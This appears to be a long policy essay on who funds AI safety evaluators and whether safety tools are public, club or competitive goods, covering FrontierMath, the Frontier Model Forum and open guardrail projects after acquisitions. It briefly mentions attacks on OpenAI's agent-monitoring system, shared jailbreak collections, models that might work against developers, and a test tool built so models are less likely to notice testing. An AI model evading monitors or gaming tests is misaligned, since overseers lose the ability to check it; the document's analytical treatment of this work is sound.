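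Philanthropy pays for work that customers wouldn't. A bank will buy a filter for fake invoices, but nobody earns money by showing that a model might one day evade human control. However, donors can stop giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Redwood Research, whose annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. These figures exaggerate the decline, because American nonprofits often have to record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, and Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 by drawing on its savings. Redwood was still operating in October 2026, when one of its employees and a colleague from METR spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. But its assets had fallen from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and it couldn't have continued at that rate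 for long.

### One donor network, with ties to one lab

The ICML study discussed earlier found that a few funders dominate. Critics are most worried about Coefficient Giving because of its founders and donors. Its main funder is the charitable organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Gyges says its primary funders are also investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient and used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

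Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, has similar connections. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. He has also given Epoch AI $600,000 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades labs on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on the grading method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's grade three times, most recently to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts suggest that SaferAI isn't simply doing its donor a favour. The connection could still have affected the ranking, because SaferAI could grade every lab harshly and still put them in the wrong order.

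Nobody has shown that Coefficient or Tallinn told an evaluator what to conclude. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced a grant. The essay's figures for Coefficient's spending are inconsistent. It gives about $336 million as the amount spent on AI safety since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all such funding, but also as the total of Coefficient's grants to all causes since 2011.

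A large donor can have a lot of influence without giving orders. Grant-makers naturally support people whose judgment they trust, and those people have often worked with them or with each other. An evaluator who thinks that labs should stop training frontier models altogether may never get a first grant, and that kind of bias wouldn't show up in any published report. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers, complained in 2026 of "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, so he had an obvious reason to be disappointed. The refusal may have been sensible, since labs had meanwhile added similar features to their own products, but he had few other funders to approach.

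METR's links to this network have weakened. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2022, but it has since found donors outside the network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Gyges counters that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million METR raised in 2026, it makes up about 14% of that total, which is enough to matter, but METR could manage without it.

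Personal ties are harder to diversify away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, and suggests that METR pay an outside firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. Such a review would be fairly cheap and informative. Recruiting only people with no friends in the labs would be much harder, because few people outside those social circles know how to run these tests.

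The critics also disagree about which way the bias would run. Gyges fears that evaluators will be too gentle with Anthropic. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, worried more about exaggeration. The same donors funded both evaluators and policy groups that wanted governments to require evaluations, so the policy groups were in effect campaigning for more work for the evaluators. Alarming results also attracted more attention than dull ones, and could benefit labs by making their models seem impressive.

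Both worries could be correct, since an evaluator might exaggerate how capable models are in general and still be too generous about how carefully one lab handles them. Switching to commercial funding would create its own conflicts of interest. Leicht mentions a campaigner who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thought the bill had already lost political support because of it.

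Donors have not really denied the problem. Coefficient published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", which amounts to asking others to dilute its influence. Epoch AI addresses the concern with rules about its work. It considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project, and it prefers projects whose results it can publish. These rules help when a sponsor wants to change a chart, but not much when the sponsor might not renew a grant that pays for most of the staff.

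Anthropic's wealth may soon make the question more pressing. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* valued at up to $37.8 billion. Even 1% of that would be $378 million, several times what METR raised in 2026. METR's rule would stop a founder from donating to it directly. It is less clear what METR would do if a founder gave the money to a grant-maker, which then chose METR on its own initiative. Strictly, such a donation would come neither from a lab employee nor at an employee's direction, but the profits of a company METR assesses would still be partly funding it.

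### FrontierMath

In the best-known case of a lab paying for a test and getting special access to it, OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard and mostly secret mathematics problems, from Epoch AI. Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 without initially disclosing OpenAI's role. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

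Few people noticed OpenAI's role until January 2025, when users of the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch had held back. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

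No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a lab can benefit from a test without training on it. If researchers try 20 versions of a model on the same problems and keep the best, they are partly choosing the version that happened to do well on those problems, and its score will overstate its ability. Other labs couldn't do this, so the scores weren't fully comparable even if everyone at OpenAI kept the agreement.

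Epoch itself later tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, which shows that it was willing to publish a result unflattering to OpenAI, its sponsor. The score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the version OpenAI tested in December was different and used more computing power.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. It lists OpenAI's commission alongside its other contracts. In March 2025 Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences later funded a pilot of a new version with only unsolved problems. Using unsolved problems is a stronger safeguard than a verbal promise because nobody has solutions to give a lab in advance.

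OpenAI is still involved. Epoch's list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for the unsolved problems, both under OpenAI's name. A mathematician considering contributing a problem can now learn of OpenAI's involvement beforehand.

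## Is safety tooling a public good, a club good or a competitive moat?

The harm a lab does by keeping a safety tool to itself depends on what kind of good the tool is. If a hundred developers can use it as easily as one, shutting out the other ninety-nine wastes most of its value. But if the lab built the tool only because it expected to shut them out, forcing it to share may mean that nobody builds the next one.

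### Rivalry and exclusion

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable, meaning someone can keep people from using them. Paul Samuelson set out the first idea in 1954, when he described a good for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits Richard Musgrave with adding excludability in 1959. Textbooks usually cite Samuelson for the whole definition, but Desmarais-Tremblay shows in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* that Musgrave was the first to combine the two tests, in 1969.

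Rice is a private good because it is rival and excludable. Fish in the open sea are rival but hard to fence off. National defence is a public good because it is neither rival nor excludable. A film in a half-empty cinema is a club good, because one more viewer costs nothing but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. James Buchanan developed the theory of club goods in 1965. The members of a club share the cost and limit access to those who have paid (Marciano, 2021, *James Buchanan*).

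A moat has the same two properties as a club good, but a cinema will sell a ticket to almost anyone, while a lab with a moat refuses to sell its tools to rivals because it earns more when they don't have them.

Goods can also change type. Radio was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters block people who hadn't paid. The law also affects whether owners can exclude people. A fence protects land mainly because courts will back the owner. A software vendor can turn a club good into a public good in minutes by publishing its test code under an open licence, and it can't take back the copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that government funding can make a good public, because private companies then have no reason to invent a way of charging for it. Whether a safety tool is a public good therefore depends partly on what its owners and funders decide.

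### A $12 million tool

A hypothetical testing tool costs $12 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five labs. Its total value is $20 million, so the labs would gain $8 million overall if they built it together. But a lab that paid for it alone would lose $8 million, so no lab builds it alone.

| Arrangement | Gain to the lab that builds or joins | Combined gain of the five labs |
|---|---|---|
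| Nobody builds the tool | 0 | 0 |
| One lab builds it and gives it away | –$8m | $8m |
| Five labs form a club and pay $2.4m each | $1.6m | $8m |
| One lab builds it for exclusive use, worth a further $9m | $1m | $1m |

The club works only if it can exclude a lab that doesn't pay. Otherwise each lab would prefer to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. If the other four paid $3 million each, they would each gain $1 million, while the fifth would gain $4 million without paying. If the club can withhold the tool, a lab that refuses to pay gains nothing, whereas it would gain $1.6 million by joining.

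Buchanan thought that the size of the group mattered a lot. In a large group, people assume that nothing they do will affect anyone else's behaviour, so they keep their money. In a small group, such as five labs, members can watch each other and respond, and some will contribute even without a gatekeeper.

The club's $2.4 million fee, however, would keep out a university team that valued the tool at $500,000, even though giving the team access would cost almost nothing once the tool existed. The club could offer universities a discount, as long as it could stop labs from using the discounted version.

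The last row of the table shows the moat case. A lab that can win customers by having the only copy of the tool gets $13 million of value for $12 million, so it builds the tool and keeps it to itself. The net gain is then $1 million instead of $8 million. Even that may be too high, because if the extra $9 million is profit taken from the other four labs, the five labs together end up $8 million worse off than if nobody had built the tool.

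With these numbers, though, the lab would have preferred a club, which would have earned it $1.6 million. Exclusive use would be better than a club only if it were worth more than $9.6 million extra. Even after building the tool alone, the lab could sell access to its four rivals for $3 million each. It would give up the $9 million advantage but collect $12 million, and each rival would still gain $1 million.

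So the tool becomes a moat only if the labs are bad at making deals or exclusivity is worth a lot. Both are plausible. Each rival has a reason to understate the $4 million the tool is worth to it, as Samuelson expected people to do with public goods. Rivals may also refuse to rely on a tool that a competitor controls, as Google's retreat from Scale AI suggests. And if exclusive use is worth more than $16 million extra, the most the four rivals would pay altogether, no licensing deal can match it.

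### Sorting the parts

"Safety tooling" covers things with very different properties, and it makes more sense to classify them one at a time.

| Part | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude people? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test code | No | Until it is public | Club good, then public good |
| Guardrail weights | No, although running them takes computing power | Until they are public | Club good, then public good |
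| Published methods | No | Rarely, without a patent | Public good |
| Secret test questions | Only if someone exposes them | Yes | Club good for a limited group |
| Attack data from customers | No | Yes | Moat, or club good if owners pool it |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Access to an unreleased model | A little | Yes, the lab decides | Club good whose members the lab picks |
| Published verdict | No | No | Public good |

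The code for a safety test, access to the model and the expertise to interpret the results are worth much less separately. Anyone can have the code for testing what a model knows about pathogens, but they can't use it on an unreleased model unless the lab grants access, and they may not learn much without a biologist who can interpret the answers. Labs and experts therefore have a lot of power over how useful the free code is.

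An open licence gives only partial protection when a company buys a vendor. The licence covers the code, but the engineers' labour is a private good, which the buyer can redirect to other work.

Once an evaluator publishes a report that a model is dangerous, everyone can read it, including people who would have paid for it. No reader has much reason to pay in advance, so the money has to come from the lab, a donor or the government. Evaluators' conflicts of interest come largely from relying on these funders. A bank, by contrast, pays for its own red-teaming report because it can keep the report private.

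Shared standards would be another public good, but few exist. The Frontier Model Forum reports that without technical standards for frontier tests, assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results. An evaluator that spent a year writing a standard would help all its competitors and might earn nothing from it.

### Why some tests have to stay secret

A secret test is non-rival only while it stays secret. An evaluator can put the same 500 questions to a hundred models without making them less useful, but if the questions and answers get into a lab's training data, its next model may memorize them. A high score could then reflect either capability or memorization.

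A survey of club theory on FindLaw explains that new members lower the average cost of a club good but eventually cause crowding. Crowding is only roughly equivalent to what happens to a secret test, which can work well for years and then suddenly become useless, rather than degrading gradually as a swimming pool does when it fills up.

To see how this limits the size of a club, go back to the $12 million tool and imagine that it is a set of secret questions, worth $4 million to each user while it stays secret and nothing afterwards. Each user has a 5% chance of leaking it:

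| Users | Chance that nobody leaks it | Expected value to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | $3.43m | $4.00m | –$0.57m |
| 5 | 77% | $3.10m | $2.40m | $0.70m |
| 10 | 60% | $2.39m | $1.20m | $1.19m |
| 20 | 36% | $1.43m | $0.60m | $0.83m |

Ten users is the best number for the members, because three can't cover the cost and twenty are too many to trust with a private test. If the chance of a leak rose to 10% per user, each lab in the five-lab club would pay $2.4 million for an expected benefit of $2.36 million, a small loss. Excluding some users is therefore part of what makes this kind of test useful, even to people who dislike private tests.

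An evaluator can't easily keep its test questions from the lab whose model it is testing. To test an unreleased model, it usually has to send the questions to the lab's servers, where the lab could record them. The evaluator can ask the lab to promise not to, or hold some questions back for a later check, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Replacing the questions regularly and publishing the old ones is safer but costs more.

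Secrecy can also make results harder to replicate. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a full replication may be impossible if it would reveal sensitive techniques or a company's intellectual property. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping only the live questions secret and publishing the rest, including the marking rule, the number of attempts and some retired examples.

The rules for using a test need much less protection than its contents. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House framework for reviewing frontier models that was still secret in September 2026. Large companies had read it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. Some details may have been sensitive, but showing the rules to some companies early lets them prepare while smaller competitors guess, with no obvious benefit for the security of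 the tests.

### Harm that falls on everyone

A guardrail failure at a bank mostly harms the bank and its customers. But if a frontier model helps someone release a pathogen, anyone could be a victim, including people who have never used AI and the staff of other labs. Protection against that kind of harm looks a lot like a public good such as national defence.

If a lab can't afford a good safety test and releases a dangerous model, the labs that paid for the test suffer too. Withholding a safety tool therefore differs from refusing to sell someone a cinema ticket, which leaves the other customers no worse off.

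Imagine that each of three labs has a 3% chance per year of causing a disaster that would ruin all three, and that a new tool halves the chance at any lab that uses it. Without the tool, each lab's chance of ruin is about 8.7% a year. A lab that keeps the tool to itself reduces this only to 7.3%, since its rivals can still ruin it. If it shares the tool with both rivals, the chance falls to 4.4%. Even a selfish lab should want to share, provided it takes the danger seriously and doesn't gain too much business from being the only lab with the tool.

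Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a larger model on the same idea. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake in the future, but each lab counts only its own loss. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. The model deals with how fast labs develop AI, so it supports the public-good view of safety tooling only indirectly.

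One lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move everyone closer to the same danger. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

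The numbers are illustrative, because Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario, not from any measurement. In this model, safety work alone reduces the risk fairly little. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe while racing would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. Better tools could be a public good and still be a poor substitute for slowing down. But even the common rule is based only on the labs' own losses. Everyone else has more at stake than the labs do, which strengthens the argument for public funding.

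*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Nine were about safety evaluations, and none were about controlling models that might work against their developers. This is roughly what the public-good view predicts, since labs did the most research where it could also improve their products.

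But the count misses unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues list reasons for not publishing, such as to avoid helping competitors, to avoid showing attackers how to beat a safeguard, or just not wanting to write a paper. The pattern has probably also changed since 2024. OpenAI has since let outsiders attack the system that monitors its agents, which is the sort of work that was missing.

### Sharing among members

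The best case for treating safety tooling as a club good is that labs already share some of it this way. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). It covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

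The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum has also used the members' information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. It considers some of its material too sensitive to publish.

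Jailbreaks are well suited to sharing within a club of labs. Publishing a hundred working ways to get pathogen advice from a model would help attackers at least as much as defenders. If no lab told the others, each would have to discover the same hundred jailbreaks itself, perhaps after somebody had used them. A comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that a lab's lawyers may also be more willing to approve sharing research with other labs than publishing it, because private sharing poses less risk to the company's image.

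The Frontier Model Forum is clearly a club in Buchanan's sense. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also provide evidence of safety reviews that may delay a release, support outside evaluations and promise at least three years of funding, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

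That list leaves out xAI and every Chinese lab, as well as the hypothetical bank and its guardrail vendor, which might have a use for the jailbreaks. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This would help with the main weakness of the club view, which is that a lab outside the club can still cause a disaster for everyone inside it.

It is hard to tell how well the club works. The Forum's public account doesn't cover how much each member has contributed or how quickly the others fixed their models. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see how the Forum deals with a member that takes information and never offers any. Six companies should be able to spot an obvious free rider, but they would find it harder to spot a member that shares minor weaknesses and hides an embarrassing one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing,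 Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies are still holding things back. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other.

Three of the members are planning a smaller club. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that they want to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly be modeled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

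The new body could supply the common standards that evaluators lack, and three labs may agree on them faster than thirty would. But the labs may also agree on tests that suit their own models, or that a smaller company can't afford to run. If customers and regulators came to expect the body's approval, the club would start to act as a moat shared by its members.

### Safety as a selling point

A company that expects a tool to give it an advantage over its rivals has a good reason to pay for it. In the $12 million example, if the labs can't organise a club, the choice is between a tool that one lab uses and no tool. The exclusive tool at least protects that lab's customers, and it may push the other labs to build something better.

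Hundreds of vendors sell safety tools, so businesses clearly pay for safety. Delaney and colleagues think a reputation for safety probably also helps labs attract customers and staff. A bank choosing between two equally capable models may well pick the one that is harder to fool with a fake invoice. If a lab published its best defence against fake invoices, competitors could copy it, and the bank would have one less reason to choose that lab's model.

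Customer data is perhaps the best candidate for a lasting moat. When fraudsters attack one customer's agent, the vendor can use the attempt to train the guardrail that protects all the others. A better guardrail attracts more customers, whose agents attract more attacks to train on. A new competitor starts with none of this data. Labs can do the same on a larger scale, because so many people use and attack their models.

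The depth of this moat depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. Suppose the share of attacks that a guardrail misses is inversely proportional to the square root of the number it was trained on. If a guardrail trained on 10,000 attacks misses 4%, one trained on 40,000 misses 2% and one trained on 160,000 misses 1%. A newcomer with a quarter of the leader's data always misses twice as many attacks, but the gap shrinks from two percentage points to one as both datasets grow. At some point many customers will accept the gap in return for a lower price. A newcomer can also generate attacks automatically or start from public collections.

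Old data loses value, however. If fraudsters change their methods every month, seeing the latest trick first matters more than having a huge archive. The vendor with the most customers will usually see it first, and a rival can't overcome that advantage just by copying an old dataset.

The main problem with treating safety tooling as a competitive moat is that its owner profits when rivals' systems fail. That may be tolerable when a chatbot offends someone, but it is a poor incentive when a failure could kill people who aren't customers of any of these companies.

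### Who invests along the supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out who would pay for safety if everyone cared only about profit. Tsoy assumes that one provider supplies an AI model to several identical firms that compete for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies bear the losses from such accidents, through fines or damaged reputation, and the provider bears none directly.

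First the provider chooses how much safety data, *n*, to use in training. It then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. Each firm adds some safety data of its own, *k*, and finally decides how much to sell. The effective amount of safety data behind each firm's chatbot is

*k* + *n*^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful for cancelled bookings than the agency's own. More data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. The part of a firm's unit cost that safety work can reduce is *b* divided by the effective data raised to the power β.

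Competing firms turn out to invest more than would maximise the whole industry's profit. A safer agency has lower costs, so it sells more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain, but for the industry they cancel out. Tsoy's formulas imply that cutting its costs is worth more to the firm than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(*m* – 2)) ÷ (2 – γ)

where *m* is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is also 0.5, each firm ends up with about 76% more effective safety data than the industry would choose if it acted together.

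"Too much" here means too much for the industry's profits, not necessarily for everyone. Tsoy also calculates a market-welfare optimum, which includes what customers gain from the products. In the example just given, firms invest slightly less than this optimum, and they would exceed it only if there were more of them or their products were more alike. The basic version of this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, but an appendix adds it.

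The provider's safety work benefits every firm at once, so it is non-rival within this market. But the provider is paid only through fees, and it has to split the benefit with each firm. With equal bargaining power, flat subscription fees and ρ = 0.5, the provider uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still add some of their own. The firms would be better off if they all paid more and the provider did more, but none can arrange that in a private negotiation, because each would be paying for something that also helps its rivals.

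The provider can also invest more in safety than is optimal for the industry. If it does so much that the firms stop adding data of their own, competition between the firms can cause this overinvestment, because the provider's fees then reflect the customers the firms hope to win from each other. Moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider changes nothing in the model, because the provider charges more. Adding competing providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment the same, assuming firms find it costly to switch.

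For the hypothetical bank, this means the market may supply plenty of guardrails while labs do too little to make the underlying model resist fake invoices. The supply of guardrails fits the moat view, because a guardrail helps the bank compete with other banks. The labs' lack of effort is the free-rider problem again, and a club of banks might solve it by jointly paying a lab to fix the model.

None of this applies to catastrophic risk, which Tsoy deliberately excludes. The analysis covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. A travel agency wouldn't bear the costs of a pandemic that someone else started with the same model, and even if it did, it could lose no more than it owned. The overinvestment result therefore doesn't show that competition will keep frontier models safe.

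The model also assumes that AI gives firms only a modest cost advantage, so none go out of business, and that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. Both assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but the second seems optimistic because safeguards can block legitimate uses, as when a bank's fraud checks stop an honest payment.

### What evidence would settle it

Customers' behaviour after an accident would be a good test of the moat view. If one lab has a serious safety failure and its customers move to other labs, safety gives those rivals an advantage. If customers of every lab cut back instead, the labs share the damage and have more reason to help each other. Sales data from before and after several incidents could show which happens, although the labs hold most of it. The Irregular break-ins wouldn't help much because they involved four labs at once.

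The Frontier Model Forum could test the club view, without revealing any jailbreaks, by publishing how many weaknesses each member reports and how long the others take to fix them. If the club works, members should fix shared problems faster than outsiders do, and no member should receive much more than it contributes.

To test whether its customer data gives it a competitive advantage, a vendor could train copies of its guardrail on a tenth, half and all of its private attacks, and another copy on public data alone, then test them all on attacks from the following month. If the public-data copy did nearly as well as the others, the advantage would be small. Vendors have little reason to run this experiment in public, since investors would also see the results, but an acquirer could ask for it before paying $400 million.

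If a lab pays much more for exclusive use of a test than for ordinary use, it presumably expects to gain from its rivals not having it. The closures of Neptune and Humanloop don't show that the buyers expected such a gain, because they may have wanted only the engineers. A lab turning down a rival's good offer for a finished tool that cost almost nothing to share would be stronger evidence.

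## How far do free and open tools protect users?

A company that buys a vendor can stop selling the vendor's product, but it can't take back free software that thousands of people have already copied. A bank that builds on free tools therefore has some protection if their maker is acquired. That protection is limited because a guardrail becomes less effective without regular updates, and an open licence doesn't oblige anyone to provide them.

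### The main free tools

Some of these tools are open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. Others are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own computers, although the maker usually keeps the training data private.

| Tool | What it does | Maker | Licence | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs evaluations | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | New version in September 2026 |
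| Petri | Probes a model for deception and other bad behaviour | Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | MIT | Version 3.0 in May 2026 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Applies rules to a chatbot's conversations | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Version 0.22.0 in May 2026 |
| Llama Guard | Open-weight filter for text and images | Meta | Meta's own | Version 4 in April 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Open-weight filter that follows the user's written policy | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | Released in October 2025 |
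| Granite Guardian | Open-weight filter that also flags unsupported answers | IBM | Apache 2.0 | Version 3.3 in 2025 |
| Qwen3Guard | Open-weight filter for 119 languages | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | Released in September 2025 |

The MIT and Apache licences let people do almost anything with the code, including sell it. Meta's licence bans some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

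Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the closest thing evaluators have to a shared framework. A developer supplies the tasks and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the tasks on a model and records what happens. More than 240 people have contributed to it. According to AISI, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". The institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) was at least the 271st small revision in its release series, so the tool is clearly being maintained.

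Ready-made tests are harder to maintain than the framework that runs them. A companion library, Inspect Evals, had more than 90 tests by September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) came out on 23 November. But the library's maintainers at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact have had to ask for donations. They argued that users would otherwise be stuck with unmaintained research code.

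Petri uses one language model, the auditor, to hold long conversations with the model under test and try to draw out bad behaviour. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluations nonprofit. The accompanying release added Dish, which tests a model with the instructions and software it has in real use, so that it is less likely to notice the test. Rival labs may be more willing to rely on Petri now that Anthropic no longer controls it.

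The open-weight filters differ mostly in who writes the rules. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard mainly sort text into categories that their makers chose. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the bank could write its own policy, such as "flag any uploaded document that asks for a change to an account", and rewrite it the next day without training anything. Qwen3Guard supports Welsh, which is relevant to the bank's case, but its makers trained it to spot harmful content more than instructions hidden in an invoice.

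Six of the seven tools in the table began at companies that train AI models or sell the chips that run them. A guardrail model is usually an existing language model with some extra training, so a company that already has a language model has done most of the work. Free filters also make customers more comfortable deploying models, which helps NVIDIA sell more chips. These companies therefore have a fairly dependable motive to give tools away, but none is obliged to release another version.

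Shared projects depend on the same companies to some extent. ROOST, a nonprofit that maintains free online-safety software, started in 2025 with backing from OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, as well as foundations. It also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. EvalEval, the research coalition that compiles test scores, is more academic and shares results and reporting formats rather than the filters the other projects share.

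### What the owner keeps

The history of LLM Guard is a warning to anyone who relies on a free guardrail. Protect AI gave it away under the MIT licence, with 15 scanners for incoming text and 20 for a model's replies. Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025. LLM Guard's last release came out the next month, and its owner archived the project on 9 July 2026, so people can still copy the code but nobody can change the original. Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, describes it as having been the default choice for developers who wanted a free guardrail. (Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product and would like those developers as customers.)

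Protect AI might have dropped a free product even if no one had bought the company. Either way, the bank could keep running LLM Guard, which would still catch the attacks it could detect in 2025. But it would miss newer ones, and nobody would fix security holes in LLM Guard or in the many packages it depends on.

Anyone may fork the code, and one fork is available on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. It fixes bugs, supports newer versions of Python and includes a scanner with more than ten patterns for attacks on agents. These changes are useful, but adding patterns is easier than retraining the fork's language models, which requires fresh examples of attacks. A vendor gets these from its customers, but a fork usually doesn't. Ben considers an unmaintained fork essentially the same as the archived repository.

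The owner also keeps the name, so a fork needs a new one. A developer who types the old name will still get the frozen version, perhaps without realising. Whoever holds the account that publishes a package has a lot of power over its users. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI's package under the company's name. Researchers spotted it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package*. The code's open licence did not protect anyone who had installed that version in the meantime.

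Hosted services are the easiest part of a tool for an owner to shut down. Guardrails AI ran the models for some of its filters on its own servers, and customers installed the filters from its private registry. It closed both services in August 2026, shortly before Harvey announced its purchase of the company. Guardrails AI set the cutoff at 6 August, while a profile by AI Engineer gives 25 August. The company moved the filters to PyPI, where users can install them without an account, and told customers to run the models on their own machines or rent servers for them. The closure inconvenienced customers but left them less exposed to Harvey's later decisions.

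### Four projects after a sale

| Project | Buyer | Licence | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Palo Alto Networks | MIT | One more release, then archived |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | About 500 changes from April to August 2026 |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey | Apache 2.0 before the sale | No changes in the first few weeks |
| Phoenix | Dynatrace | Elastic License 2.0 | 17 releases in 50 days |

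So far, Promptfoo looks healthy. Its project page showed 8,187 commits, or recorded changes, in April 2026. A personal copy of Promptfoo from August has 8,699. The copy's owner may have added a few, but most of the roughly 500 additional commits must be new work on the original. In November, Promptfoo still had a free MIT-licensed core and still supported models from Anthropic and Google. Commit counts don't show who did the work, so users can't use them to judge how much the project depends on OpenAI's staff.

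The free version also has limits that predate the sale. The research firm Sacra describes a cap on how many red-teaming probes free users can run. By default, the program calls Promptfoo's servers to write many of its attacks. A fork could remove the cap but would need its own supply of attacks.

Guardrails AI is the most worrying of the three recent cases. beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) lists 79 contributors to the project but, as of early October, no changes since 26 August, two weeks before Harvey announced the deal. A few weeks without changes prove little, since the team had just changed jobs. But Harvey immediately put the whole team to work on its own products and announced no plans for the free framework. Before the sale, depscope's *guardrails-ai* listed a single maintainer for the package on PyPI, so there may be no outsider ready to take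 over.

Cankurt's *LLM Guard* advises people leaving LLM Guard to consider NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI. LLM Guard's owner had abandoned it, but a bank that switched to Guardrails AI would have adopted a project whose owner had reassigned its engineers.

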